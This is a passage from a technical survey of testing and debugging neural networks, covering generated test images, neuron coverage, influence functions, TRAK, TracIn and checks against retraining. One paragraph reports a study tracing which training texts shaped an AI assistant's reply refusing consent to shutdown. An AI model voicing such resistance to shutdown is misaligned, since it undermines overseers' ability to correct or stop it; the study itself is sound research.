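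How often a generated image test is wrong depends heavily on the generator. In *DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025), one model captions a photograph, a second changes details in the caption that should not affect the label, and a third generates the new scene. Human reviewers judged that more than 99.7% of the images made from a large set of everyday photographs kept their original label.

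Other generators do much worse. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) describes a search for images of handwritten digits that a classifier gets wrong. Human assessors accepted only 11 of 25 (44%) as valid examples of the intended digit. Restricting the generator to more typical images raised the share to 80% at best.

Automatic filters are of limited help in removing invalid test inputs. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) reports that earlier validity checkers agreed with people at most 78% of the time. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) reports that image classifiers became less accurate as a program made larger changes to their test images. Seven people checked the program's filter on 699 unfiltered images and agreed with it on 521. The filter had passed 79 images that lacked the labelled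 object and rejected 99 that contained it.

Tests for current language models often consist of whole scenarios, with a role, a task and tools. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two people reviewed 160 automatically written scenarios about risky behaviour by AI agents. They recorded defects in 13, most often an unclear role or task, or a scenario that did not match its risk category. They also gave each scenario an overall pass or fail verdict, and disagreed about 13 of the 160. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which covers 24 leading models, takes the safer approach of having people review every machine-written scenario before using it.

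### Neuron coverage

A tester also needs to know when she has tested enough. Programmers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests have run. This is nearly useless for a neural network, because almost every input runs the same lines and only the numbers differ. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons, the network's internal units, instead. For a set of tests T and a threshold t,

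coverage(T) = (number of neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one test in T) / (number of neurons)

*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes an example network with six neurons. One input pushes four of them above 0 but only one above 0.75, so coverage is 67% at the first threshold and 17% at the second. In the paper's eight real networks, average coverage fell from 86% at a threshold of 0 to 1.2% at 0.75.

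Coverage can also guide a search for failures. Fuzzing means feeding a program randomly altered inputs, and a coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the altered inputs that make the program do something new. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) adapts this to neural networks. The tool picks an input from a collection, changes it at random, runs the network and records its activations. If no earlier input produced activations within a set distance of these, the tool adds the new input to the collection so later changes can build on it. It separately checks each output for the failure the tester is looking for.

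Odena and Goodfellow deliberately trained a digit classifier with a badly written loss function. The classifier reached 98% accuracy, and no image in the dataset caused a numerical error, but the fuzzer quickly found inputs that made the calculation return "not a number". The oracle problem does not arise because that output is wrong for any image. The experiment is good evidence that fuzzing can find rare numerical faults, but it is not good evidence that coverage helps to find wrong diagnoses.

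Most of the evidence suggests that higher coverage does not expose more wrong predictions. Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 sets of 100 test images with adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image to fool the network. They added a term to the attacks that rewards more varied activations, then measured whether sets with higher coverage fooled the network more often. Of the 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold, only two showed a strong positive correlation and 33 showed a negative one. Sets with higher coverage also tended to contain less natural images.

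The negative correlations may partly reflect the study's design. An attack that has to vary the activations has less freedom to fool the network, and its average success rate fell from 65% to 35% as the weight on variety increased. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe their finding as a lack of correlation and do not call coverage useless. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) had already argued that the faults credited to high coverage probably came from the adversarial search itself.

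Later researchers proposed many other measures. One of the most prominent, NLC, uses the variance and covariance of the neurons' outputs. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that NLC can fall when someone adds tests. For example, if two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. NLC's designers suggested ignoring tests that lower the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests, and it varied by up to 10.42% in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

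*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage measures on language models by comparing input edits that made the model wrong with similar edits that left its answer unchanged. In one group of models, a measure that counts neurons with unusually high or low outputs rose by 0.221 with the harmful edits and 0.216 with the harmless ones. Averaged over all measures and types of model, the difference was about 0.3 percentage points. Coverage mostly responded to new text, whether or not the model got it wrong. It usually rose with the variety of the inputs, so a low value can still suggest that a tester's examples are too alike.

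### What a failed test locates

A failed behavioural test can help identify what a network responds to. If pasting the tag onto an X-ray changes the diagnosis, something about the pasted patch affects the output. The engineer can then paste a blank patch of the same size to check whether the patch's edges cause the change. If only the real tag changes the diagnosis, she knows that the network responds to the tag, but not which training images led to this response or whether some of their labels were wrong.

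*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that someone testing another company's model may never have seen its training data. A developer can sometimes work around a failure by changing the prompt or filtering the outputs, without finding the cause.

Different models can fail the same test for different reasons. On neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian", Google's service failed 7.6% of Ribeiro and colleagues' tests and BERT failed 94.6%. The researchers could explain BERT's failures because they had trained it on reviews labelled only as positive or negative, but they could not determine from the test results why Google's service failed.

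## Which training examples caused an error?

The most direct way to find which training images led the network to use the hospital's tag is leave-one-out retraining. The engineer removes one image, trains the network again, measures how much the wrong output changes, and repeats this for every other image. With 100,000 training images, this takes 100,000 training runs. An influence function estimates the same changes without retraining.

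### Deriving the influence function

Influence functions come from 1970s statistics. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them into deep learning. The method changes a training example's weight slightly, instead of removing the example, and calculates how fast the trained parameters change in response.

Let ℓ(z, θ) be the loss on one example z, L(θ) the average loss over the n training examples, and θ̂ the parameters that minimise L. At the minimum the slope is zero, so ∇L(θ̂) = 0. Now give z a little extra weight ε. Training minimises L(θ) + εℓ(z, θ) instead, and at the new minimum, θ̂_ε, the slope of this sum is zero:

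∇L(θ̂_ε) + ε∇ℓ(z, θ̂_ε) = 0

Let Δ = θ̂_ε − θ̂ be the distance that the parameters have moved. If Δ is small, the slope at the new point is roughly the old slope plus the rate at which the slope changes, multiplied by Δ:

∇L(θ̂_ε) ≈ ∇L(θ̂) + HΔ = HΔ

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average loss. The entry in row j and column k is how fast the loss's slope along parameter j changes as parameter k changes, so H describes how the loss curves.

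The other term, ε∇ℓ(z, θ̂_ε), is nearly the same as ε∇ℓ(z, θ̂), because the gradient changes only slightly between the two points and ε makes the difference smaller still. This leaves HΔ + ε∇ℓ(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, and therefore

Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. To get the effect on a test example, multiply the movement of the parameters by the gradient of the test loss:

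change in test loss ≈ (1/n) ∇ℓ(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

If the result is positive, removing z would raise the test loss, so z was helping; if it is negative, z was doing harm. An example has more influence if the model fits it badly, because its gradient is large, or if its gradient points in a direction where the loss is nearly flat. A gradient of 1 moves a parameter ten times as far where the curvature is 0.1 as where it is 1, because the same movement raises the loss on the other examples less.

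### Four numbers

The smallest possible case is a model with one parameter, θ, fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the squared loss ℓ(x, θ) = ½(θ − x)². The best fit is the mean, 4. The gradient for the number 10 is θ − x = 4 − 10 = −6. The second derivative is 1 for every example, so H = 1. The estimated effect of removing 10 is

Δ ≈ (1/4) × 1 × (−6) = −1.5

The true change is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. The estimate is much more accurate for a small change in weight. Lowering the weight of 10 from 0.25 to 0.24 moves the fit by −0.0606, and the formula gives −0.06. Removing the 10 entirely is a large change in a dataset of four, and the formula still uses the curvature of all four examples. The estimate is three-quarters of the true change for each of the four numbers, so it still ranks them correctly.

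The formula also estimates the effect on the loss for a new case. If the model predicts 4 and the right answer is 1, the loss is ½(4 − 1)² = 4.5. The estimated change in loss from removing the training value 10 is 3 × (−1.5) = −4.5, and the actual change is −4.

The estimates become less accurate when several examples are removed at once. Adding the separate estimates for 3 and 10 gives 0.25 − 1.5 = −1.25, but removing both changes the fit by −2.5, from 4 to 1.5. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) proposed a correction for groups, since removing a large group can change the parameters substantially. Group estimates matter when many examples share a spurious signal, because removing one tagged X-ray would hardly change the classifier if thousands of others carry the same tag.

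### Avoiding the full Hessian

The pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues trained has nearly 7 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 48 trillion entries. Storing the Hessian in 32-bit numbers would take about 194 terabytes, and inverting it would be even harder.

Koh and Liang never build it. A program can calculate the product of H and any list of numbers v in about the time it takes to calculate a gradient, because Hv is just the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v. Repeating such products gives the inverse. Starting from r₀ = v, the program computes

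rⱼ = v + (I − H)rⱼ₋₁

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves v unchanged. If H is the single number 0.5 and v is 1, the results are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2, which is 1/0.5. The program does this once for the test example, and then multiplies the result by the gradient of each training example.

The derivation also assumes that training found a single best set of parameters. But developers usually stop training a network before it reaches a minimum, and many sets of parameters may fit the data equally well. The Hessian can then have directions with zero or negative curvature, which make its inverse meaningless or very large. The usual remedy, called damping, adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction.

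Even without building the Hessian, the repeated products may take thousands of steps for each test example. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation that needs less computation, based on Kronecker-factored curvature (K-FAC). K-FAC ignores curvature between layers. Within a layer, it assumes that the inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at the outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the Hessian has a trillion entries. K-FAC replaces this block with two matrices of a million entries each, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients. Their Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other, approximates the full block. Inverting the two small matrices gives the inverse of this approximation.

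Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC, a version of K-FAC that keeps the directions K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each one from the data. This let them study language models with up to 52 billion parameters, while the largest model studied before then had 300 million. They had to leave out the attention layers and searched only a fraction of the training text.

In one test, Grosse and colleagues looked for the training passages that most influenced an AI assistant's reply that it did not consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages shared short strings of words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the top passages included a scene in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. The influences were calculated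 for pretrained models, while the reply came from an assistant with further training, so the results can't show what the further training contributed. Grosse and colleagues also found that influence was usually spread over many passages, so a developer looking for one bad document that caused a reply will often not find one.

### Shrinking the gradients

A second problem is storing a gradient for every training example. For the pneumonia network, one gradient takes up 28 megabytes, so 100,000 of them would take up 2.8 terabytes. Multiplying each gradient by the same random matrix can reduce it to 4,096 numbers, so that all 100,000 fit in 1.6 gigabytes. This random projection roughly preserves the dot products between gradients, which the influence calculation needs.

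Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, combined this with a second simplification. They treat the network's output as if it changed in a straight line when the parameters change. The network then behaves like logistic regression, a simple classifier for which statisticians already had a good leave-one-out estimate, except that its inputs are gradients instead of pixels. With φ for a projected gradient and Φ for the table of all the training examples' projected gradients, the score of training example i is

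φ(z_test)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label of example i, so examples it already fits well receive little weight. The matrix ΦᵀΦ replaces the Hessian but has only one row per projected dimension. Networks that start from different random parameters behave differently, so TRAK averages its scores over several networks trained on random subsets of the data. It then sets the small scores to zero.

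Training the networks for this average takes a modest amount of extra compute. Datamodels, the main alternative to TRAK in accuracy at the time, can require training tens of thousands of networks on random subsets of the data, and TRAK was 100 to 1,000 times faster on two standard tasks.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves, for a simplified setting, that TRAK's projection can shrink the scores of truly influential examples more than those of unrelated ones. If the projection keeps too few dimensions, the two may become impossible to tell apart. Keeping more dimensions makes the projection slower, as *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (2024) measured.

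TrackStar, from *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), applies projected gradients and an approximate Hessian to language models with up to 8 billion parameters. It scores all 365 million training passages against each query. Some earlier searches saved time by first discarding passages that shared few words with the query, which risks losing passages related to it only in meaning.

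### Following the training run

EK-FAC and TRAK normally work from the end of training, so they ignore when the network saw each example. TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced, instead adds up what happened along the way. When gradient descent takes a step on training example z with learning rate η, the loss on a test example falls by about η∇ℓ(z, θ) · ∇ℓ(z_test, θ). If the two gradients point the same way, the step helps the test example, and if they point in opposite directions, it does harm. TracIn adds up this product over a few checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training:

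TracIn(z, z_test) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(z, θᵢ) · ∇ℓ(z_test, θᵢ)

Suppose the fit to the four numbers has reached θ = 2 and the test value is 1. The test gradient is 1, and the gradient for the number 10 is −8. With a learning rate of 0.01, a step on 10 should raise the test loss by 0.01 × 1 × 8 = 0.08. The step actually moves θ to 2.08 and raises the loss from 0.5 to 0.583, an increase of 0.083.

TracIn is easy to program because it needs no Hessian, but it no longer estimates what would happen without the example. Garima and colleagues see this partly as an advantage. If the data contain two copies of an image, removing one may change nothing even though the two together matter, but TracIn assigns influence to both. The derivation is exact only in the limit of very small steps on one example at a time. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls that way of training unrealistic,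 and in practice TracIn divides the effect of each step among the examples in the batch. Garima and colleagues recommend using checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling steadily, because most gradients are tiny late in training.

TracIn also ignores how later training alters the effect of an early step. In the four-number example, the curvature is 1, so with a learning rate of 0.1, each later step on all the data multiplies any earlier change in θ by 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9. After 20 steps, only 12% of the change remains. If the curvature were 0.01, 98% would remain. Unrolling calculates this effect exactly by following every change through all the later steps. It normally requires storing the parameters at each step, and by 2024 no one had done it exactly on a network with more than about 300,000 parameters.

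Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, made this practical with a method called SOURCE. It divides the training run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. With the six checkpoints used in the paper, it takes about six times as much compute as an EK-FAC influence estimate. Unlike the standard influence function, SOURCE can handle a network whose training stopped early, or one trained first on one dataset and then on another. It loses any detail within a segment, such as the exact step at which an example appeared. With only one segment, it nearly reduces to the damped influence function, with the damping determined by the learning rate and the number of steps.

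*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the derivative exactly, even for large networks. It works backwards through the training run, storing a few intermediate states and recomputing the rest. For one test image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, this took 15 minutes on one GPU, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. However, MAGIC has to repeat the work for each test example, and each repetition takes three to five times as much computation as training the network. Explaining 1,000 wrong diagnoses would therefore take as much computation as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs, whereas the computation for TRAK and EK-FAC hardly grows with the number of test examples.

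MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, so that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect of that change. Many standard training programs aren't smooth in this sense. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the calculation then misses the influence of the data used in those steps. MAGIC keeps the random starting parameters and the order of the data fixed, which suits an engineer who wants to know why this particular network made an error. If she plans to retrain from a new random start, she would need to average over several runs.

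### Finding wrong labels

The most common use of influence estimates in debugging is to find wrong labels. An example's self-influence is its influence on its own loss, computed by using z as both the training example and the test example in the formula. In the four-number case, ∇ℓᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ is 9 for the number 1, 4 for 2, 1 for 3 and 36 for 10. If the 10 were a typo for 1.0, ranking the examples by this value would put the error first. Wrong labels also tend to rank high, because little else in the data supports them.

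Koh and Liang tested whether self-influence helps find mislabeled examples, using 4,147 emails after flipping the spam labels of 10% of them. Checking the emails in order of self-influence found the wrong labels faster than checking those with the highest training loss first, and much faster than checking at random. But the model was logistic regression, for which the theory works well.

Garima and colleagues ran a similar test with a deep network on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They changed 5,000 of the labels (10%) to the incorrect class that an earlier network had scored highest, which makes the errors more realistic than random ones. The 10,000 images (20%) with the highest TracIn self-influence included more than 80% of the wrong labels. When the images were ranked by influence functions or by a third method, representer points, the top 20% included less than 50%. By the end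 of training, the network fitted 99.6% of its training labels, including most of the wrong ones, so their final gradients must have been small. TracIn probably did better because it also used checkpoints from before the network had memorised the wrong labels.

Both TracIn and the influence functions used only the network's last layer in this test. There, the dot product of an example's gradient with itself is simple:

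‖y − p‖² · ‖x‖²

The vector x is the example's embedding, p is the list of predicted probabilities, and y is the label written as 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Suppose the network gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". The first factor is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 if the photograph is labelled "cat", and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62, which is 81 times as large, if it is labelled "dog". TracIn's ranking here therefore largely reflects how far the network's predictions were from each label during training.

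*Confident Learning* (2019) uses this disagreement without any gradients. It starts with predictions for each example from a model that was not trained on that example. For each class, it averages the predicted probability of that class over the examples with that label, and uses the average as a threshold. If images labelled "cat" get an average "cat" probability of 0.7, an image labelled "dog" with a "cat" probability of 0.75 counts as a likely cat. Counting these cases for every pair of classes also gives an estimate of how often annotators confuse the two. The method found label problems in ImageNet, Amazon reviews and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and outperformed other recent methods at finding label errors on CIFAR-10.

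Garima and colleagues did not compare influence estimates with confident learning or a ranking by loss, so their 80% result does not show that influence estimates are worth the extra effort. Confident learning is sensible to try first because it needs only the model's predictions.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the label errors that confident learning flagged in CIFAR-10 did not match the ones people recognised. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, ranked the original MNIST digits by self-influence and judged 16 of the top 20 to be mislabelled or ambiguous. That is encouraging, but an ambiguous digit may have the right label, and they did not report how many a simpler ranking would have found.

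A person has to check the flagged examples, since an unusual example with a correct label can rank as high as a mislabeled one. For example, the tag-reading classifier gives untagged pneumonia patients low scores, so their correct labels would look suspicious. An engineer who deleted the top-ranked examples without checking them would remove the X-rays that could teach the network to recognize pneumonia without the tag.

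### Tracing errors to shared training data

Influence estimates can also find the cause of an error when all the labels are right. Koh and Liang used data on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict which of them would soon return to hospital. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. The researchers removed 20 of the children who had not, so that three of the remaining four had returned. A model trained on the remaining data got many children in the test data wrong. Its coefficients did not reveal the problem, because 14 of its 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child. But when the researchers calculated influences for one of these errors, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

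This case was favourable because the model was simple and the fault was confined to four records. If thousands of X-rays carry a tag, no single one will stand out like this. It may help to start from many errors and look for the training data they share.

*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* does this with a method called InfEmbed. In principle, one could describe each test example by a list of the influences of all the training examples on it, and group the test examples with similar lists. Errors in the same group would then have similar causes in the training data. Since such a list is as long as the training set, InfEmbed approximates the inverse Hessian using about 100 directions, H⁻¹ ≈ MΛ⁻¹Mᵀ, and gives each example the short vector

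μ(z) = Λ^(−1/2) Mᵀ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

The dot product of two such vectors is the estimated influence of one example on the other, so examples with similar vectors have similar lists of influences. InfEmbed groups the vectors with k-means. For each group with many errors, it finds the "slice opponents", the training examples that most harm the model's performance on the group as a whole.

The paper tested InfEmbed on the planted slices that Eyuboglu and colleagues had built for Domino. The mean Precision@10 was:

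| Data | Method | Rare group | Spurious correlation | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | InfEmbed | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| | Domino | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Medical images | InfEmbed | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| | Domino | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Brain recordings | InfEmbed | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| | Domino | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

InfEmbed did better in eight of the nine comparisons. Its lead was largest for rare groups in images and close to zero for spurious correlations in medical images, the case most like the hospital's tag. On part of the SpotCheck benchmark, it found 91% of the planted weaknesses, compared with 85% for PlaneSpot, but this 6-point gap is smaller than the stated uncertainty of 9 points. It also reported more false weaknesses (15%, compared with 7% for PlaneSpot).

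These scores measure whether InfEmbed finds the right test examples, not whether it finds the right training data. The experiment most relevant to training data followed Adebayo and colleagues' set-up with hand X-rays. The researchers added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training image of one age group and left the test images unchanged. For each signal, the worst slice consisted of test images from that age group, and around 80% of its opponents were training images with the signal. But every training image from the age group had the signal, so the 80% would be the same if the opponents were selected only because of their age group. Adding the signal to only half of the group's images would have separated the two explanations.

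The researchers also ran InfEmbed on data with no planted faults. On a set of news articles, it returned nine slices that contained about 92% of the model's errors, with a combined accuracy of 3%. In one slice, most articles were labelled "science/technology" but the model predicted "business". Many of these articles were about the business of technology companies, so the labels may have been wrong. On ImageNet, one slice contained both vine snakes and analogue clocks. Its strongest opponents all showed a clock hand, and the researchers took this to mean that the network confuses clock hands with snakes. That is plausible, but they did not test it by removing those images and retraining.

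To debug the tag-reading classifier, the engineer would give InfEmbed test X-rays that include untagged pneumonia patients, because it can only find kinds of error that occur in its test data. If InfEmbed works well, it will group those patients together and list tagged training images as their opponents. She would still have to look through the images and notice the tag, because influence estimates identify whole training examples, not the part of each image that mattered.

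## Do influence estimates agree with retraining?

An engineer can check an influence estimate against the result of leave-one-out retraining. The two usually agree closely for simple models such as logistic regression, but often don't for deep networks. Researchers disagree about whether the problem is with the estimates or the comparison.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation of the influence function assumes that training has reached a true minimum, that the curvature there is positive in every direction, and that retraining cannot end up in a different minimum. Networks usually violate all three assumptions, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that this leaves the formula undefined.

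Suppose a tiny classifier scores an X-ray as a × tag + b × lungs, where each input is 1 if the sign is visible and 0 if not. Every training patient has both signs and a target score of 1, so any a and b that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. Raising a and lowering b by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the curvature in that direction is zero and the Hessian has no inverse. Gradient descent changes a and b by equal amounts here, so it ends at (0.5, 0.5) if it starts from (0, 0), and at (0.8, 0.2) if it starts from (0.6, 0). The two resulting classifiers learned from the same data, but the first would give a new patient with diseased lungs and no tag a score of 0.5, and the second would give 0.2.

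*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) notes that, even when the loss has several minima, the influence formula holds at any minimum where the loss curves upwards in all directions and predicts how that minimum moves. But a network retrained from a new random start may end up at a different minimum.

### The finding that estimates are fragile

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence estimates with retraining on networks of increasing size. They measured agreement with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. They started with an iris-flower classifier small enough for them to calculate the whole Hessian. The correlation was 0.97 when they trained it with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that adds positive curvature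 in every direction, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

The tests on larger networks used the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence on it. On handwritten digits, the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters but only 0.22 for ResNet-50, a standard deep image network. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it was 0.63 for a network with 13 layers and 0.36 for ResNet-50. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, both measured correlations were below 0.15.

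These figures depend on how the team retrained. To save time, they continued training the finished network for a few more steps without the example, rather than starting again from random parameters. On ImageNet, they also continued training with all the images, and the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.68. The extra training could therefore easily hide the effect of removing one image, as Basu and colleagues acknowledge.

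### The reply that they answer a different question

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the disagreement with retraining into five parts:

- Retraining starts from the initial parameters, while the formula describes a change that starts from the trained ones.
- Damping, which makes the Hessian invertible, also holds the parameters near their trained values.
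- If training stopped early, retraining to a lower loss adds the effect of further training.
- The formula treats the network's response to a change in weight as a straight line.
- Programs only approximate the inverse Hessian.

In tests on image, language and other models, most of the disagreement came from the different starting point, the damping and the unfinished training. The straight-line assumption and the approximate inverse mattered much less. Bae and colleagues concluded that the estimates are fairly accurate answers to a question other than "what would retraining do?". They call the quantity that the estimates approximate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the set of parameters θ that minimises

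(1/n) Σᵢ D(f_θ(xᵢ), f_θˢ(xᵢ)) − (1/n) ℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

where θˢ is the trained network's parameters, z is the example to remove, and D (a Bregman divergence) measures how far a prediction has moved. For the squared loss ½(θ − x)², D is half the squared difference between the new and old predictions. Minimising the whole expression makes the network fit z less well while keeping its parameters, and its predictions on the training data, close to what they were.

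Fitting a single value θ to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows why the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) can be more useful than retraining. Suppose training has reached θ = 2 on its way to the mean, 4. Training to the end without the 10 also gives 2, so a comparison with the current model would suggest that the 10 has no influence. The PBRF replaces every training value with the current prediction, 2, and subtracts a quarter of the loss on 10. Without damping, it minimises ½(θ − 2)² − ⅛(θ − 10)², which gives θ = −0.67, a change of −2.67. The influence formula gives a change of ¼ × (2 − 10) = −2. Both show that the 10 is pulling the fit upwards.

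On handwritten digits, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and compared the estimated changes in test loss with three references. The Spearman correlations were:

| Network | Retraining from the start | Further training without the example | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
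| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 removals, unrelated rankings often have correlations of up to 0.4 in either direction, so the near-zero correlations with retraining don't rule out weak agreement. The match with the PBRF is too strong to be due to chance.

Later work has largely accepted this view. Grosse and colleagues adopted the PBRF for their study of large language models, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses it instead of retraining as the reference for estimates about groups of examples. However, a good match with the PBRF shows only that the calculation is accurate, not that deleting an example would correct the next network. Bae and colleagues argue that tasks such as finding wrong labels don't need an exact prediction of retraining, which is reasonable because a person can check each flagged label. But an engineer deciding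 which X-rays to remove before training again does need to know what retraining would do.

### Retraining is noisy

A single retraining run is also a poor reference. Training involves random choices, mainly the starting parameters and the order of the examples, which a programmer fixes with a number called a seed. Changing the seed can alter a network's outputs more than removing one example does.

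Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured this in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, using training sets of 150 handwritten digits and 500 photographs, small enough to remove every image in turn. They trained ten networks with each image and ten without it, and kept five checkpoints from each run. For each pair of training and test images, they tested whether the average change in loss differed from zero. If removing an image never had an effect, the p-values should average about 0.5. When the starting parameters varied, they averaged 0.33 for digits and 0.69 for photographs. When only the order of the examples varied, they averaged 0.03 and 0.49. For most pairs of photographs, the effect of removing one image was too small to distinguish from the noise, and one X-ray out of 100,000 would normally matter even less. Nguyen and colleagues found a clear effect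 for some pairs, and they advise trusting influence estimates only for pairs like these.

Averaging over many runs can recover a small effect. Suppose removing an X-ray raises a patient's loss by 0.01 on average, while a new seed typically changes the loss by 0.05. The difference between the averages of n runs with the X-ray and n runs without it has a standard error of 0.05 × √(2/n). Reducing this error to 0.005, half the size of the effect, takes 200 runs of each kind. An effect one-tenth as large would take 20,000 of each.

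Mlodozeniec and colleagues found this pattern in a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. They removed single examples and predicted the new outputs by unrolling, which follows each removal's effect through the whole training run. The correlation between predicted and retrained outputs was close to zero for individual runs, but approached 0.9 when they averaged over hundreds of seeds before comparing. They call leave-one-out "not broken, just noisy". This is only indirect evidence for influence functions because the test used unrolling, although the two methods agreed closely on the same data late in training.

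Averaging over retrained networks can also hide effects. In a curve-fitting example, removing one training point hardly changed the average prediction but made the retrained networks disagree much more. On handwritten digits, the team ranked random subsets of the training data by their effect on the output's average and by their effect on its variance. Only 11% of the subsets in the top tenth of one ranking were also in the top tenth of the other, close to the 10% expected by chance. If an error appears with some seeds and not others, a ranking by average effect could easily miss the examples responsible.

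Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, ran a larger test on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. LoRIF is an influence method that saves storage by compressing each projected gradient. The team took 1,024 Wikipedia passages and chose 50 at random before calculating any scores. They trained one model on all the passages and 50 models that each left out a different one of the chosen passages. They repeated this with 50 seeds, for 2,550 training runs in total. Models with the same seed shared their starting parameters and data order.

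After averaging over the seeds, the mean Spearman correlation between the estimated and measured effects was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA, the method it builds on. If both quantities are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.4 means the estimate puts two random passages in the right order about 64% of the time. This is clearly better than guessing but not good enough to rely on for a single passage. The influence scores were also averages over 50 trained models, while an engineer usually has one. The 95% interval for LoRIF, 0.385 to 0.408, understates the uncertainty because it accounts for the choice of the 487 test passages but not the choice of the 50 removals.

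### Removing random halves

Because single removals have such small effects, researchers more often use the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced with TRAK. It tests whether influence scores predict what happens when a network trains on different random subsets of the data. For one test example, the steps are:

1. Draw many random subsets, for example 100 different halves of the training data.
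2. Train on each subset and record the loss on the test example.
3. Add up the influence scores of the examples in each subset to predict which subsets will do best.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual rankings.

The LDS is the average of this correlation over many test examples. Suppose four training examples A, B, C and D have scores of 0.5, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.4, where a positive score means that the example helps:

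| Subset | Sum of scores | Loss after training |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| A, C | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B, D | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| C, D | −0.5 | 1.2 |

The scores predict the lowest loss for A and B, but the actual loss is slightly lower for A and C. The rest of the order is right, so the correlation is 0.8.

Li and colleagues measured the LDS on GPT-2 small with 232,585 Wikipedia passages, training five models on each of 100 random halves of the passages. EK-FAC scored 0.39, LoRIF 0.34, LoGRA 0.31 and TrackStar 0.26. A plain dot product of projected gradients, with no correction for curvature, scored 0.06, and ranking passages by the similarity of their embeddings scored 0.01. Correcting for curvature is therefore worthwhile, at least on this measure, though EK-FAC took 20 hours to score 487 test passages and LoRIF took under five minutes.

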